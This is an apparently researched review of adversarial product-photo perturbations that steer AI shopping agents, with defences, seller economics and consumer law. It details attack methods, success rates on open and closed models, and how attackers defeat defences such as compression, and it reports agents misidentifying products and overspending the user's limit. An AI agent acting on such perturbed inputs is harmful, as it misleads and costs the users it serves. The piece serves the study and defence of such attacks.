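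The attacks may also transfer differently because they target different parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues change only the photo's embedding, and encoders with similar training may embed photos in similar ways. PRAC and WebMirage also shape what the language model does with the photo's vectors. Language models from different families may process those vectors quite differently, which would fit the failures to transfer between families. WebMirage transferred poorly between LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3 Vision and OpenFlamingo even though all three have CLIP encoders, and this suggests that the later layers matter.

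That explanation is still a conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to compute both kinds of perturbation on the same surrogates and show them to the same closed model on the same page. PriceBlind doesn't clearly belong to either kind, because it targets both the click and the embedding, and Qian and Kang don't report which target carries over to the closed models.

The best-supported explanation is that misperceiving a photo often doesn't change the agent's choice. Jiang and colleagues' perturbations often made GPT-4.1 mistake one object for another, but a perturbed photo raised a product's selection rate by only seven percentage points. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between misperception and choice with GPT-4V. On a shop page, the agent can also read titles and choose other suitable products, whereas an agent shown only two photos of watches has no other information to use.

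If this is right, a seller can probably make a closed agent misjudge a product's appearance, but will usually gain only a modest number of sales from it. Researchers could easily test this by placing the perturbed watch in the mock shop at several sizes, with and without its title, and asking GPT-5.4 both what the photo shows and which watch to buy.

### Pages the attacker has never seen

Transfer to a new page is a separate problem from transfer to a new model. Han and colleagues tested page transfer on the public websites by moving the product or changing its competitors after optimising the photo. The table gives success rates averaged over the five models that ran the SeeAct agent. "Seen" pages have the arrangement used during optimisation.

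| Type of site | WebMirage, seen | WebMirage, unseen | Adapted Chameleon, seen | Adapted Chameleon, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 93.8% | 91.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Accommodation | 94.4% | 91.0% | 18.6% | 9.0% |
| Tutoring | 91.2% | 87.6% | 18.4% | 8.2% |
| Home services | 74.0% | 67.8% | 9.6% | 3.2% |

On unseen pages, WebMirage's success rate drops by only a few points, while Chameleon loses more than half of its already low rate. The adapted captioner attack, which Han and colleagues optimised on a single screenshot, drops to between 0% and 5.5%. An attacker therefore has to optimise a perturbed photo on many page arrangements for it to keep working on new pages.

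"Unseen" here means only that the product moved between positions with the same function and nearly the same size, while the rest of the page stayed the same. Han and colleagues don't test bigger changes, such as a redesigned site or a phone layout. They also left out agents that click on screen coordinates and tested only ones that choose from a list of labelled elements. Several of the agents in Seip and Hein's tests clicked on coordinates.

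Display size may be a bigger obstacle for a real seller than the earlier figures suggest. When the photo filled only 2% of the screenshot, WebMirage's success rate ranged from 52.4% on LLaVA-1.6 to 68.2% on Phi-3 Vision. But Han and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each size. A seller uploads one file, which the shop may show at one size in search results and another in a row of recommendations. A perturbation computed for a large thumbnail might succeed considerably less often than these rates when the shop shows the photo at 2% of the screenshot.

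These tests also didn't include uploading the images, so no marketplace had resized or compressed the files. Zhang and colleagues say their pictures survive common kinds of image degradation, and that even a screenshot of one is enough to mislead reverse image search, but they give no rates for this. Compression weakens both PRAC and WebMirage, though an attacker can partly prepare for it.

### How listings reach a deployed agent

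All of the page experiments assume that the agent looks at a screenshot. According to Seip and Hein, a large and growing number of deployed computer-use agents run on Qwen3-VL models. PRAC's results are directly relevant to these agents, but Seip and Hein give no count or market share, so the number of exposed agents is unknown. The best-known computer-use products, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run on those companies' own closed models, and the evidence that attacks can steer these models is much weaker.

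An agent can also shop without opening a web page. A merchant may supply a product feed, a regularly updated file with each product's title, price, stock level and photo link. As with other structured data, the photo matters only if the software passes it to a VLM. The model may then get a larger and clearer picture than a thumbnail.

A switch from screenshots to feeds could therefore make agents either safer or more vulnerable. A VLM that receives each photo separately is in much the same position as the models fooled in the Rolex example, except that it also has the title and price. Du and colleagues' perturbed photos moved products up a ranking in this format, though the attack had full access to the model. None of the attacks in the table above was tried on an agent that shops through a feed.

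The photo could also affect which products reach the agent's model. If the company behind the agent uses image embeddings to retrieve products, a perturbation might get the seller's listing into the shortlist, much as it promoted new products in the older recommender systems. This is a plausible extension of the recommender experiments, but the agent studies don't test it.

A checkout protocol, by contrast, hardly affects the seller's chances of getting its product chosen, because the agent uses it only after choosing. The protocol is a standard way for an agent to send an order and a payment to a shop. It might prevent a wrong total or an unauthorised payment, but it would process an order for the watch with the perturbed image like any other.

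A marketplace's policy on independent agents also affects which agents an attack can reach. If the marketplace shuts them out, its sellers' photos can steer only its own assistant, and an attacker needs a perturbation that works on that one model. Han and colleagues' agents browsed Amazon, Walmart, Target and two other retailers, but this doesn't show that those retailers allow independent agents. Of the 73 retail runs that failed after the agent had picked the attacker's listing, pop-ups stopped 46 and login pages stopped 11. These numbers understate how often shops obstruct agents, because Han and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent could complete without an attack.

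### Evidence from live shops

The researchers carried out all the attacks in the four papers behind these transfer results, and none of the papers describes a real seller using a perturbed photo to win sales from agents. Zhang and colleagues discuss what platforms should do "if" such attacks start to appear, which implies that they knew of none. They reported their findings to xAI in February 2026, because its assistant Grok answers questions about pictures on the social network X, and received no reply. Han and colleagues reported theirs to SeeAct's developers.

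The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that sellers aren't using adversarial images, because each purchase can look normal and a rival sees only that its own sales have fallen. The clearest sign would be a jump in how often agents pick a listing after its photo changes, and only the marketplace or the agent's developer has the records to detect that.

The company could detect a strong attack more easily than a weak one. Suppose agents pick a listing on 20% of pages with the original photo. If the new photo raises that to 84%, as PRAC did on average, about ten page views with each photo would be enough to notice. A rise from 20% to 25%, closer to what sellers have achieved on closed models in the screenshot tests with many products, would take about 1,100 views of each photo for an 80% chance of detection. Even then, the company would have to rule out that the new photo was simply better.

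Companies that looked for strong attacks on a widely used agent would see them, but might not publish what they found. Weak attacks could go unnoticed for a long time. The lack of a public case is stronger evidence that attacks are hard to detect than that they would fail.

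## Defences and what they cost

Steering is hard to block because most safeguards for agents check for something abnormal, such as a command hidden in a web page, an untrusted site or a dangerous action. A perturbed photo contains no command, appears on a marketplace the user trusts, and leads to an ordinary order, such as a t-shirt for someone who asked for one. Seip and Hein point out that a filter checking only the action can't distinguish a steered purchase from one the agent would have made anyway.

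Han and colleagues tried two such filters against WebMirage, their attack on the agent's click command. WebGuard, which rates the risk of each action before the agent takes it, left the attack's success rate at exactly 91.9%. WebSentinel, which searches the page's text for planted instructions, lowered it to 86.5%. Neither filter did much harm to normal tasks. The agents still completed 100% of them with WebGuard and 98.6% with WebSentinel, against 100% with no defence. (The starting figure is 100% because Han and colleagues kept only tasks that the agents could already do.)

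### Compressing and blurring the photo

A perturbation depends on fine pixel detail, so removing some of that detail may destroy the perturbation while leaving the product recognisable. JPEG compression rounds off the fine detail in each small block of the image, and lower quality settings round off more. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours.

The table shows what compression and blurring did to three attacks. The PRAC figures are averages over four models, calculated from the published results.

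| Attack | Budget | Change to the image | Attack success | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAC | 8/255 | JPEG, quality 75 | 87.2% → 22.6% | not measured |
| PRAC | 8/255 | blur | 87.2% → 25.2% | not measured |
| WebMirage | 16/255 | JPEG, quality 75 | 91.9% → 75.2% | 100% → 89.3% |
| WebMirage | 16/255 | blur | 91.9% → 82.5% | 100% → 100% |
| PriceBlind | 8/255 | JPEG, quality 50 | 82% → 72% | 96% → 94% |
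| PriceBlind | 8/255 | blur | 82% → 68% | 96% → 92% |

Compression removed nearly all of PRAC's effect. Even light compression, at quality 90, brought the selection rate down to 28%, close to the clean rate of about 21%. Darkening the image made almost no difference, presumably because it shifts all the pixels together and leaves the pattern intact.

The other two attacks held up much better. WebMirage had twice PRAC's budget, which may explain its result. PriceBlind had the same budget as PRAC and withstood stronger compression. Qian and Kang randomly resized the screenshots while computing PriceBlind's perturbations, which may have made them less dependent on exact pixel values, but nobody has tested this explanation.

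An attacker who expects compression can allow for it. When Seip and Hein included JPEG compression in PRAC's optimisation, the average selection rate after compression rose from 22.6% to 41.3%. It was highest on Qwen3-VL, at 53.3%. They reasonably conclude that compression isn't a reliable defence, but the attacker recovered less than a third of the selection rate lost to compression, so compression still weakened the attack considerably.

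Seip and Hein also object that JPEG and blur change some pixels by far more than the attacker's 8/255. The size of the change matters less for a defence, because the attacker keeps changes small to avoid attention, while a marketplace has no reason to hide that it compresses photos. The effect on the agent's normal work matters more, but Seip and Hein didn't measure it.

Han and colleagues measured how defences affected the agents' normal tasks, and the effect varied widely. Blur did not reduce task completion, while compression caused the agents to fail more than a tenth of the normal tasks. Random noise of up to 16/255 cut WebMirage's success rate to 45.7%, but the agents completed only 58.5% of normal tasks, so the noise reduced normal task completion almost as much as it reduced the attack's success.

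The side effects also depend on who processes the image. An agent that blurs its whole screenshot blurs the prices too, but a marketplace can compress photos when sellers upload them without affecting the text, because the browser draws the text separately. Many websites already compress photos to save bandwidth, so some of this protection may already be in place.

Purification is a more elaborate version of the same idea. The defender adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation too. Seip and Hein didn't test purification because they expect it to slow down every step the agent takes. A marketplace could avoid this delay by purifying each photo once, but the diffusion model might invent details, such as stitching that the real bag doesn't have.

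### Encoders trained for robustness

Developers can also train the vision encoder on perturbed images, so that small pixel changes move the embedding less. Qian and Kang tested one such encoder, Robust-CLIP, against PriceBlind, their attack on price requirements. The attack's success rate fell from 82% to 58%, and the agent's accuracy on unaltered pages fell from 96% to 93%. AdPO, which trains the model to prefer correct answers about perturbed images, lowered the success rate to 53% and accuracy to 95%.

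Robust training has little downside, but the agent still buys the expensive product more than half the time. A random choice between the two products would pick it 50% of the time, so the training may have removed most of the pull towards the expensive product without restoring the agent's ability to compare prices.

Qian and Kang suggest that robust encoders resist large, arbitrary changes to an embedding but not PriceBlind, which moves the photo's embedding towards those of ordinary cheap goods. If so, the encoders should do better against attacks that aim only to get the agent to click. Qian and Kang ran several such attacks on the same benchmark but don't report results for them against robust encoders. They also don't say whether they recomputed PriceBlind's perturbations for the robust encoders. If they didn't, an attacker who did might get higher success rates than they report.

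### Changing the agent's instructions and labels

The easiest defence is to change the developer's prompt to the model. Seip and Hein tried two additions. One is an instruction hierarchy, in which the model gives the developer's and user's instructions priority over anything on a web page. The other is a reflection prompt, an instruction for the agent to reconsider its choice, worded to avoid favouring any product. The table shows PRAC's selection rates.

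| Agent's model | No defence | Instruction hierarchy | Reflection prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 93.3% | 91.9% | 66.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 82.5% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Kimi-VL | 97.7% | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| EvoCUA (8B) | 75.4% | 67.9% | 62.3% |

The instruction hierarchy does little because a perturbed photo contains no instruction for the model to ignore. Reflection helped Qwen3-VL most, lowering the selection rate by 26.7 points, but the agent still chose the seller's product more than three times as often as with the original photo. Reflection had a negligible effect on GLM-4.6V. The perturbed photo remains in the model's input during reflection, so it can influence the second decision as it did the first. Seip and Hein don't report how either prompt affects normal tasks.

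Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the agent's answers more random, doesn't help much either. On Qwen3-VL, PRAC's selection rate stayed between 92.5% and 93.5% at every temperature Seip and Hein tried. On EvoCUA, it fell by about nine points at the highest temperature.

Han and colleagues also designed a defence specifically against WebMirage, which works by making the model write the label of the seller's listing. They replaced the labels with random codes at every step, so that a listing normally labelled A might become D7F3C9. On 630 retail tasks, this cut the attack's average success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%. It also cut the completion of normal tasks from 100% to 15.9%.

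The defence seems to work mainly by preventing the agent from completing tasks. With LLaVA-1.5, the attack succeeded 11.8% of the time, but the agent completed only 10.8% of normal tasks. Han and colleagues suggest training models to handle the random codes, but nobody knows whether the defence would still work after that training. A newer model might copy six-character codes easily, including the code for the seller's listing. The codes also probably wouldn't stop PRAC, which raises attention to the photo without targeting a label.

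### Checking the order before paying

The strongest results come from checking the purchase rather than changing the photo or the model. In Qian and Kang's version, Verify-then-Act, a separate component checks that the product meets the user's requirement before the agent acts. This reduced the PriceBlind attack's success rate from 82% to 12%, and adding Robust-CLIP reduced it to 9%. Accuracy on unaltered pages fell from 96% to 88% with the check alone and to 87% with both.

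An 8-point loss of accuracy is expensive if attacks are rare. Suppose that a share p of pages contains an attack. Without the check, the agent buys correctly on 96% of ordinary pages and 18% of attacked ones, so its overall accuracy is

96 − 78p

percent. With the check, it buys correctly on 88% of ordinary pages and at most 88% of attacked ones. The two are equal when p is about 10%. If fewer than one page in ten contains an attack, the check prevents more correct purchases than it saves.

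Counting purchases this way treats all errors as equally harmful, which is probably wrong. A successful attack in this benchmark costs the user at least $150, but if the check blocks a good purchase, the user may only have to try again. Qian and Kang don't say whether the lost accuracy comes from blocked orders or wrong ones. They also don't say where the check gets its prices, though they recommend separate text-recognition software and simple rule-based components.

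Text recognition also reads an image, so attackers could target it next, as Qian and Kang acknowledge. Taking the price from the page's underlying text or the shop's product data would be safer, because a photo can't change either. Ordinary code should also compare the price with the user's limit. Giving the same model a more accurate price might not help, because the model can still generate a reason to disregard it.

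The check could cover any requirement that the shop records as data, such as size, brand, rating or delivery date. If the data are missing or conflict with the photo, the software can stop and ask the user. Qian and Kang recommend human review in such cases.

None of this protects a user whose request has many acceptable answers. Every listing in Seip and Hein's shop is a t-shirt, so the perturbed listing would pass the check when a user asks for one. An order confirmation has the same limitation, because a user who sees a decent t-shirt has no reason to object.

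### Asking the agent to name what it sees

When a perturbation makes a model mistake one product for another, the model's explanation often reveals the error. Grok's explanation, for example, included praise for the "Air Jordan styling" of unbranded shoes. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging models to explain their reasoning. An agent could name the product in each photo before choosing, and its software could compare that answer with the title. If the agent identifies a Rolex but the title is "men's watch, $50", the software could stop the order, or leave out the photo and ask again.

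This should work fairly well against perceptual substitution but is much less promising against attacks that don't change the product's identity. PRAC, for example, uses a sample answer that names the seller's product correctly, so an agent under attack could pass the test and still choose that product.

Han and colleagues tested a related defence, a consistency check that Wu and colleagues had proposed. The check captions the page's images independently and compares the captions with the agent's interpretation. WebMirage's success rate fell only from 91.9% to 90.5%, while the completion rate for normal tasks fell from 100% to 92.5%. Wu and colleagues designed the check for attacks on captions, and WebMirage doesn't need to produce a false caption.

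The software also needs something reliable to compare the answer with, and another image tool may make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues perturbed a photo of Donald Trump towards Elon Musk, and Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk. For a perturbed photo of the serial killer Ted Bundy, Google, Yandex and Bing returned only generic results. A product's title, the manufacturer's catalogue number or the seller's earlier photos would probably be better references.

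### Screening uploads

A marketplace can screen listings before any agent processes the photos, but the detection test by Jiang and colleagues suggests that a general-purpose model would do this poorly. GPT-4.1 was told that one of eight listings had been manipulated. It found that listing 26% of the time when both the photo and the description had been optimised, 20% when only the photo had been altered, and 18.5% when only the text had been, compared with 12.5% by chance. It found listings with crude boasts in the name or description 97–98% of the time.

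Real screening would be harder because the marketplace wouldn't know which pages contain an altered listing. If one page in 100 did and the screener flagged one listing on every page, then across 10,000 pages it would flag 26 altered listings and 9,974 unaltered ones. A usable screener would need to be able to answer "none of these", and the experiment doesn't measure how well GPT-4.1 would do that.

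Jiang and colleagues describe their test as an upper bound on detection, since the model was told that there was something to find. This bound applies only to GPT-4.1 with their prompt. A marketplace could train a dedicated detector and run it on the full-size upload, where perturbation patterns are easier to see. The marketplace might also have an older photo of the same product for comparison, as the models did in Zhang and colleagues' portrait test.

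A marketplace could also test a photo's effect on agents by showing the original to half of them and a slightly blurred copy to the rest. A photo that is simply better should sell about equally well in both versions, while a perturbation like PRAC's should lose much of its advantage when blurred. An attacker could prepare for blurring, as for compression. Still, the test would measure the effect on agents' choices, and nobody would need to recognise a perturbation by eye. No published experiment seems to have tried it.

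### Tracing a photo to the camera

Provenance systems record where an image came from. Zhang and colleagues mention cryptographic checks that tie a picture to the device that took it. The camera would sign the file, and any later change to the pixels would invalidate the signature. A marketplace could refuse unsigned photos or flag them to agents as unverified.

Requiring signed images would suit news photographs better than product photos, because honest sellers crop their pictures, correct the colours and replace the background, and some use computer-generated images. A strict rule would reject all of these. A looser system could record each edit and accept the ordinary ones, but it would need to verify that an edit recorded as "colour correction" changed only the colours. The marketplace would also have to sign its own resized copies, since those no longer match the original file.

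A valid signature confirms that a camera took the picture, not that the listing is honest. The seller could still ship a different watch. Zhang and colleagues call provenance a hypothetical solution, and none of the experiments on shopping agents has tested it.

### Building around a model that makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues expect models to remain vulnerable in the near future, mainly because of how past defences have fared. Researchers have proposed defences for more than a decade, and attackers have quickly broken them or found that they worked only against a narrow set of attacks. They also argue that even a model that resisted 95% of attempts would offer limited protection, because an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and a chance of about 90% in 45.

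Seip and Hein may be more hopeful. They want the developers of open models such as Qwen3-VL to show that their models can withstand these attacks, for instance after training on perturbed images. The results so far favour Zhang and colleagues. PriceBlind still worked more than half the time against robust encoders, and compression was less effective when the attacker planned for it. Partial robustness is still worth having if it forces sellers to use perturbations that people can see.

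The case for safe systems is stronger because a price check doesn't depend on the model interpreting the photo correctly. If the shop's data list a price of $500 and the user's limit is $50, ordinary code can reject the order. The seller may still use a perturbed photo to win a choice between two suitable kettles, but can't use one to charge ten times the limit. Qian and Kang's results support this approach, although they come from old models on simple pages, and the loss of accuracy needs to be reduced.

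Choices that depend on taste remain exposed. A developer could hide the photos when a request doesn't concern appearance, although Koh and colleagues found that agents complete fewer shopping tasks without visual information. But a user who wants "a nice lamp" needs the agent to look at lamps. For such requests, the agent could return three or four options and let the user choose. The perturbation might still get a listing onto the shortlist, but it wouldn't make the lamp look better to a person. The user would have to spend a minute choosing, which is part of the work they wanted the agent to do.

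## Why sellers would do this, and which rules apply

Altering a photo makes sense for a seller only if the extra earnings outweigh the cost and risk. Allouah and colleagues measured how agents trade off price against everything else on a page. They didn't test altered photos, but their results allow a rough estimate of what changing an agent's choice is worth in money.

### How agents weigh price

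Their mock shop shows eight products from Amazon in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and a request for a good product from one of eight categories, including toilet paper, office lamps and washing machines. The request has no other requirements, and the agent puts one product in the cart.

For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the positions and multiplied each price by a random factor that fell between 0.74 and 1.35 about two thirds of the time. They also varied the ratings and review counts, and gave random products a "Sponsored" tag, an "Overall Pick" badge or a low-stock warning. This random assignment isolates the effect of the badge itself, because on a real marketplace better products tend to earn the badges.

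The researchers then fitted the choice formula used earlier, which scores each listing by adding up terms for position, badges, price, rating, reviews and the product itself. The agent picks listings with higher scores more often. The table shows how much a seller could raise the price after each change without the agent picking the product less often. A minus sign means the seller would have to cut the price.

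| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column, Claude the two middle columns and Gemini the right half of the page. The badge had the largest effect on Gemini, where it would raise a product's selection rate from 10% to 43%. The marketplace controls the badge and the position, so it can influence these agents more than most sellers can.

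The models also chose different products. When the researchers changed only the products' positions, Claude picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini picked it about 25% of the time. No model ever picked the Amazon Basics stapler. An agent's biases affect the purchases of everyone who uses it, so a seller who learns to tailor listings to a popular agent can win many customers at once.

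### What a better photo is worth

In Jiang and colleagues' photo-only test, the perturbation multiplied the odds of selection by 1.73. To convert this into a price, we need the model's coefficient on the logarithm of price, which is −2.19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Multiplying the price by λ then multiplies the odds by λ^(−2.19). The higher price exactly cancels the photo's effect when

λ^2.19 = 1.73, so λ = 1.73^(1/2.19) ≈ 1.28

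The photo therefore offsets a price about 28% higher. A $50 kettle could sell for $64 and the agent would pick it as often as before. For Gemini, an extra 0.1 stars would have the same effect.

This is only an illustration, because the two numbers come from different models and from experiments with different shops and requests. The factor of 1.73 is for GPT-4.1, whose own price coefficient is −1.612. With that coefficient, the photo would offset a price about 40% higher. The photo's effect on GPT-4.1 is also just within the range that chance could explain.

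How much of a price increase a photo can offset depends heavily on what the user asks for. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to ignore position and said that the user was price sensitive, its price coefficient went from about −1.6 to −9.2. The same photo would then offset a price only 6% higher, or $53 for the kettle. Altered photos should therefore earn sellers the most from users who make vague requests.

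A seller can use the better photo to sell more or to charge more. Suppose the kettle costs the seller $40, including fees, and at $50 an agent picks it on 10 of every 100 pages, for a profit of $100. With the better photo and the same price, the agent picks it on about 16 pages, and profit rises to about $160. If the seller instead uses the better photo and raises the price to $64, the agent still picks the kettle on 10 pages, and profit is about $240.

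As long as people make most of the purchases, the seller would probably do better to keep the price at $50, even though raising it looks more profitable. Human shoppers would see the higher price too, and a hidden perturbation does not make the kettle more attractive to them.

### An honest rewrite can do as well

Sellers can also appeal to agents legitimately. Allouah and colleagues randomly picked one product in each category and had GPT-4.1 suggest a better title. They gave it the page, the product's features and how often the agent bought each competing product, and told it not to invent anything. They compared 200 pages with the old title and 200 with the new one.

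The new titles raised the product's selection rate by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Only 6 of the 24 combinations of category and model showed a statistically significant gain. But some gains were large. A new title for a desk mat put words like "Large", "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" near the front and raised the mat's selection rate by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. The same title raised it by about 5 points with Claude and 2 with Gemini, though the gain with Gemini could be due to chance.

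The average gain with GPT-4.1 is close to the 7 points that Jiang and colleagues got from a hidden perturbation. The experiments aren't directly comparable, but a seller facing a closed agent has good reason to try changing the title first, since that is cheaper and breaks no rules.

Either kind of gain may disappear when the agent's developer updates the model. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release. The products stayed the same, but one Fitbit watch's selection rate fell by 25 percentage points, and the most popular toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The model also went from choosing slightly more often from the bottom row to choosing more often from the top. A perturbation can keep working after an update, as WebMirage's did between two versions of Phi, but a seller can't count on that and would have to keep testing.

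### How many purchases are at stake

Agents still make few purchases. Caila Schwartz of the software company Salesforce said in a November 2026 interview with KTVU (*Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*) that only about 8% of shoppers had used an agent to buy something for them. The figure comes from a Salesforce survey in which 31% of respondents had tried a personal agent, according to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026).

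Some estimates are much larger, but they cover more kinds of purchases. Salesforce forecast that AI and agents would "influence" $75.8 billion of online sales in the week of Black Friday and Cyber Monday, 21% of the worldwide total. That figure includes purchases that people made themselves after an AI recommendation. Salesforce extrapolated it from its own data, other companies' data and assumptions about the market. The company also sells shopping agents to retailers, so it has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

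Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) reports Adobe data on visits to US shops that began with a click on a link in an AI service. These visits rose 91% from the previous Cyber Monday, after growing 670% the year before. They led to a purchase 72% more often than other visits, but Adobe doesn't disclose what share of visits or revenue they represent.

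Another analytics company, Quantum Metric, found the opposite. It measured a conversion rate of 3.01% for visits from AI services in the five days before Cyber Monday, against 3.82% for all retail visits, according to etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026). It also found that automated shopping agents placed far fewer orders than people did. The companies track different shops and days, so both conversion figures may be right.

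Recommendations therefore matter more to sellers today than automatic purchases. In the KTVU interview, Schwartz said that one in five shoppers now starts in an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini. But a steered recommendation is worth less to the seller than a steered purchase, because the shopper still makes the final choice and the hidden perturbation has no effect on people.

### The seller's sums

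If agents see a kettle on 1,000 pages a month and a better photo raises its selection rate by 7 points, the seller gains 70 sales, worth $700 at a margin of $10 each. Returns will reduce that gain. RetailWire's *Did Holiday 2025 Mark a Shift Into the 'Agentic Shopping' Retail Era?* (2026) reports Salesforce's estimate that shoppers had already returned $181 billion, or 14%, of their 2025 online holiday purchases by early January. If customers return the same share of the extra kettles and each return costs the seller $5 on top of the lost margin, the seller keeps about $550.

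Buyers will probably return products more often when the photo made the agent ignore a price limit than when it only influenced the agent's choice between suitable products. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that returns also put pressure on the companies behind the agents, because other businesses can refuse requests from an agent that causes too many returns. This pressure does not prevent steering that leaves the user satisfied.

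If the marketplace suspends a seller's account, the seller loses sales from human shoppers as well as from agents. If suspension would eliminate $20,000 in earnings, a monthly gain of $550 is worth the risk only if the chance of suspension that month is below about 3%. Suspension is therefore a strong deterrent for an established shop, but a seller who opens an account for a few months and then abandons it has much less to lose.

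A seller could lower the risk by testing photos privately on a copy of the shop's results page, because only the winning photo would reach the marketplace. The most successful search in *Visual Persuasion* took about 17 rounds per image on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 11.8% to 18.8%, the seller would need to test each photo on about 400 pages, which a program can do unattended.

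A private test can still mislead the seller. The real agent may have different instructions or a different model, and a seller who tries 20 photos and keeps the best will tend to overestimate that photo's effect. Retesting that photo would correct for luck, but not for differences between the test copy of the shop and the real one.

### If every seller does it

Much of the gain disappears when competitors do the same. Five equally attractive kettles would each have a selection rate of 20%. If one seller's photo multiplies its kettle's odds by 1.73, that kettle's rate rises to about 30% and the others fall to 17.5%. If all five sellers use equally effective photos, every score rises by the same amount and every kettle returns to 20%, even though the sellers have paid for their photos.

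But if four sellers optimise and the fifth doesn't, the fifth kettle's rate falls to about 13%. Each seller does better by optimising, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if nobody did.

Attacks that draw attention necessarily conflict when several photos on the same page use them. PRAC raised one photo's share of the visual attention to about 21%, on average. Five photos on one page can't all reach that share, because their total would exceed 100%.

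In practice, the effects wouldn't cancel exactly. PRAC's results showed that some photos respond to optimisation much better than others, so the winners would partly be the products whose photos are easiest to optimise. Users would lose out when those products are worse or more expensive. Sellers who keep to ordinary photos would lose sales even if their products are better, and sellers who have to pay for constant testing may pass the cost on to customers.

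A seller who tries several photos each month and keeps the one that sells best will gradually adapt to what the agents choose, even without ever querying a model. *Visual Persuasion* raises the possibility that pictures in general will drift towards what models choose.

Allouah and colleagues changed only one seller's title at a time, and they say simultaneous changes by several sellers could amplify or dampen the gains. The closest evidence is about prices, not photos. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) simulated a market with two sellers who could make their prices complicated. When the offers were fixed, AI buyers found the best one 84% of the time with a calculator and 69% of the time with verified total prices instead. But when the sellers could respond, consumers did better with the verified totals, at least in the worst outcome for them.

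That advantage is uncertain, because the range of results included zero when Ning varied the scenarios. Still, the simulation illustrates how a defence that makes agents more accurate in tests on today's listings may help users less after sellers adapt to it.

A marketplace could try to end the competition by making the photos more alike. *Visual Persuasion* tested this by having an image model even out irrelevant differences, such as lighting and background, before the agents chose. Three passes of this editing reduced the optimised photos' advantage over the originals but didn't remove it. They also made the agents' choices depend on photo order more often. Sellers with honestly better photography would lose their advantage too.

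### What consumer law already prohibits

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The deception must also materially affect the consumer's decision, according to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on AI agents' access to websites. Both statements and omissions can be deceptive.

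According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), modern state and federal consumer statutes no longer require that the seller intended fraud. This matters for photos that a seller found by trial and error, because the seller may not know why they work.

European Union law is similar and also expects shoppers to take some care. Dickinson (2026) explains in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading practices likely to deceive the average consumer, whom it assumes to be "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect".

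These rules clearly cover visible edits that also mislead people, such as a false award badge. Saying that the edit was meant for agents is no defense. A truthful photo in better light is lawful, even if it influences agents more than it should.

### Misleading the agent or the buyer

These rules are harder to apply to a hidden perturbation, because a person who looks at the photo sees the real product. The test in consumer law is whether the practice would mislead a consumer, and there seems to be no ruling on a photo that misleads only the consumer's software.

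The case against the seller is strongest when the agent repeats its error to the shopper. If a perturbed photo makes an assistant tell a shopper that a cheap watch is a Rolex, the shopper may buy the watch because of that false statement. The seller didn't write the statement but deliberately caused it. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that the law's response to manipulative website designs depends on what the seller did, not on how the seller communicated. The same argument would cover a false claim made through an assistant.

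The law is less clear when the agent buys without explaining its choice, because the user never hears a false claim. The seller could argue that a careful consumer checks the listing, and that anyone who did would have seen an accurate photo. The counterargument is that people use agents to avoid checking every listing, and that relying on one can be reasonable. The FTC's phrase "in the circumstances" leaves room for this argument. The European description of an observant consumer may leave less, although a court could decide that even an observant consumer can't see a perturbation.

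Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, offers another argument that deceiving a shopping agent counts as deceiving its user. A seller who lies to a company's purchasing manager has arguably deceived the company. But a shopping agent is software, and lawyers disagree about how far the comparison applies. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses a long debate about whether the law can attribute knowledge and intentions to software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, by contrast, argues that the existing system is robust on the core agency questions in online shopping. These are scholars' opinions, and neither settles the question.

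*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that, under deception law, a platform may deceive consumers if it secretly slows down or blocks their agents, because the secrecy affects which platforms consumers choose. The paper treats the user as the person deceived, even though the platform acts on the agent. A similar argument could apply to a seller who secretly alters what the agent sees, though the paper doesn't discuss product photos.

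A regulator could also argue that the practice is unfair, which doesn't require anyone to be misled. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is greater than any benefit to consumers or competition. An attack that makes an agent spend at least $150 too much, as PriceBlind did in its tests, seems to fit this definition well. Substantial injury would be harder to show if the agent merely chose one suitable t-shirt over another, because most of the loss would fall on the other sellers.

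### Marketplace rules

A marketplace can act without settling these questions, because it can set its own conditions for listings. Amazon, for example, has long required the main product photo to have a pure white background and no added text. Those rules prohibit a marble kitchen background or a written instruction to the agent in that photo, whether or not anyone was deceived.

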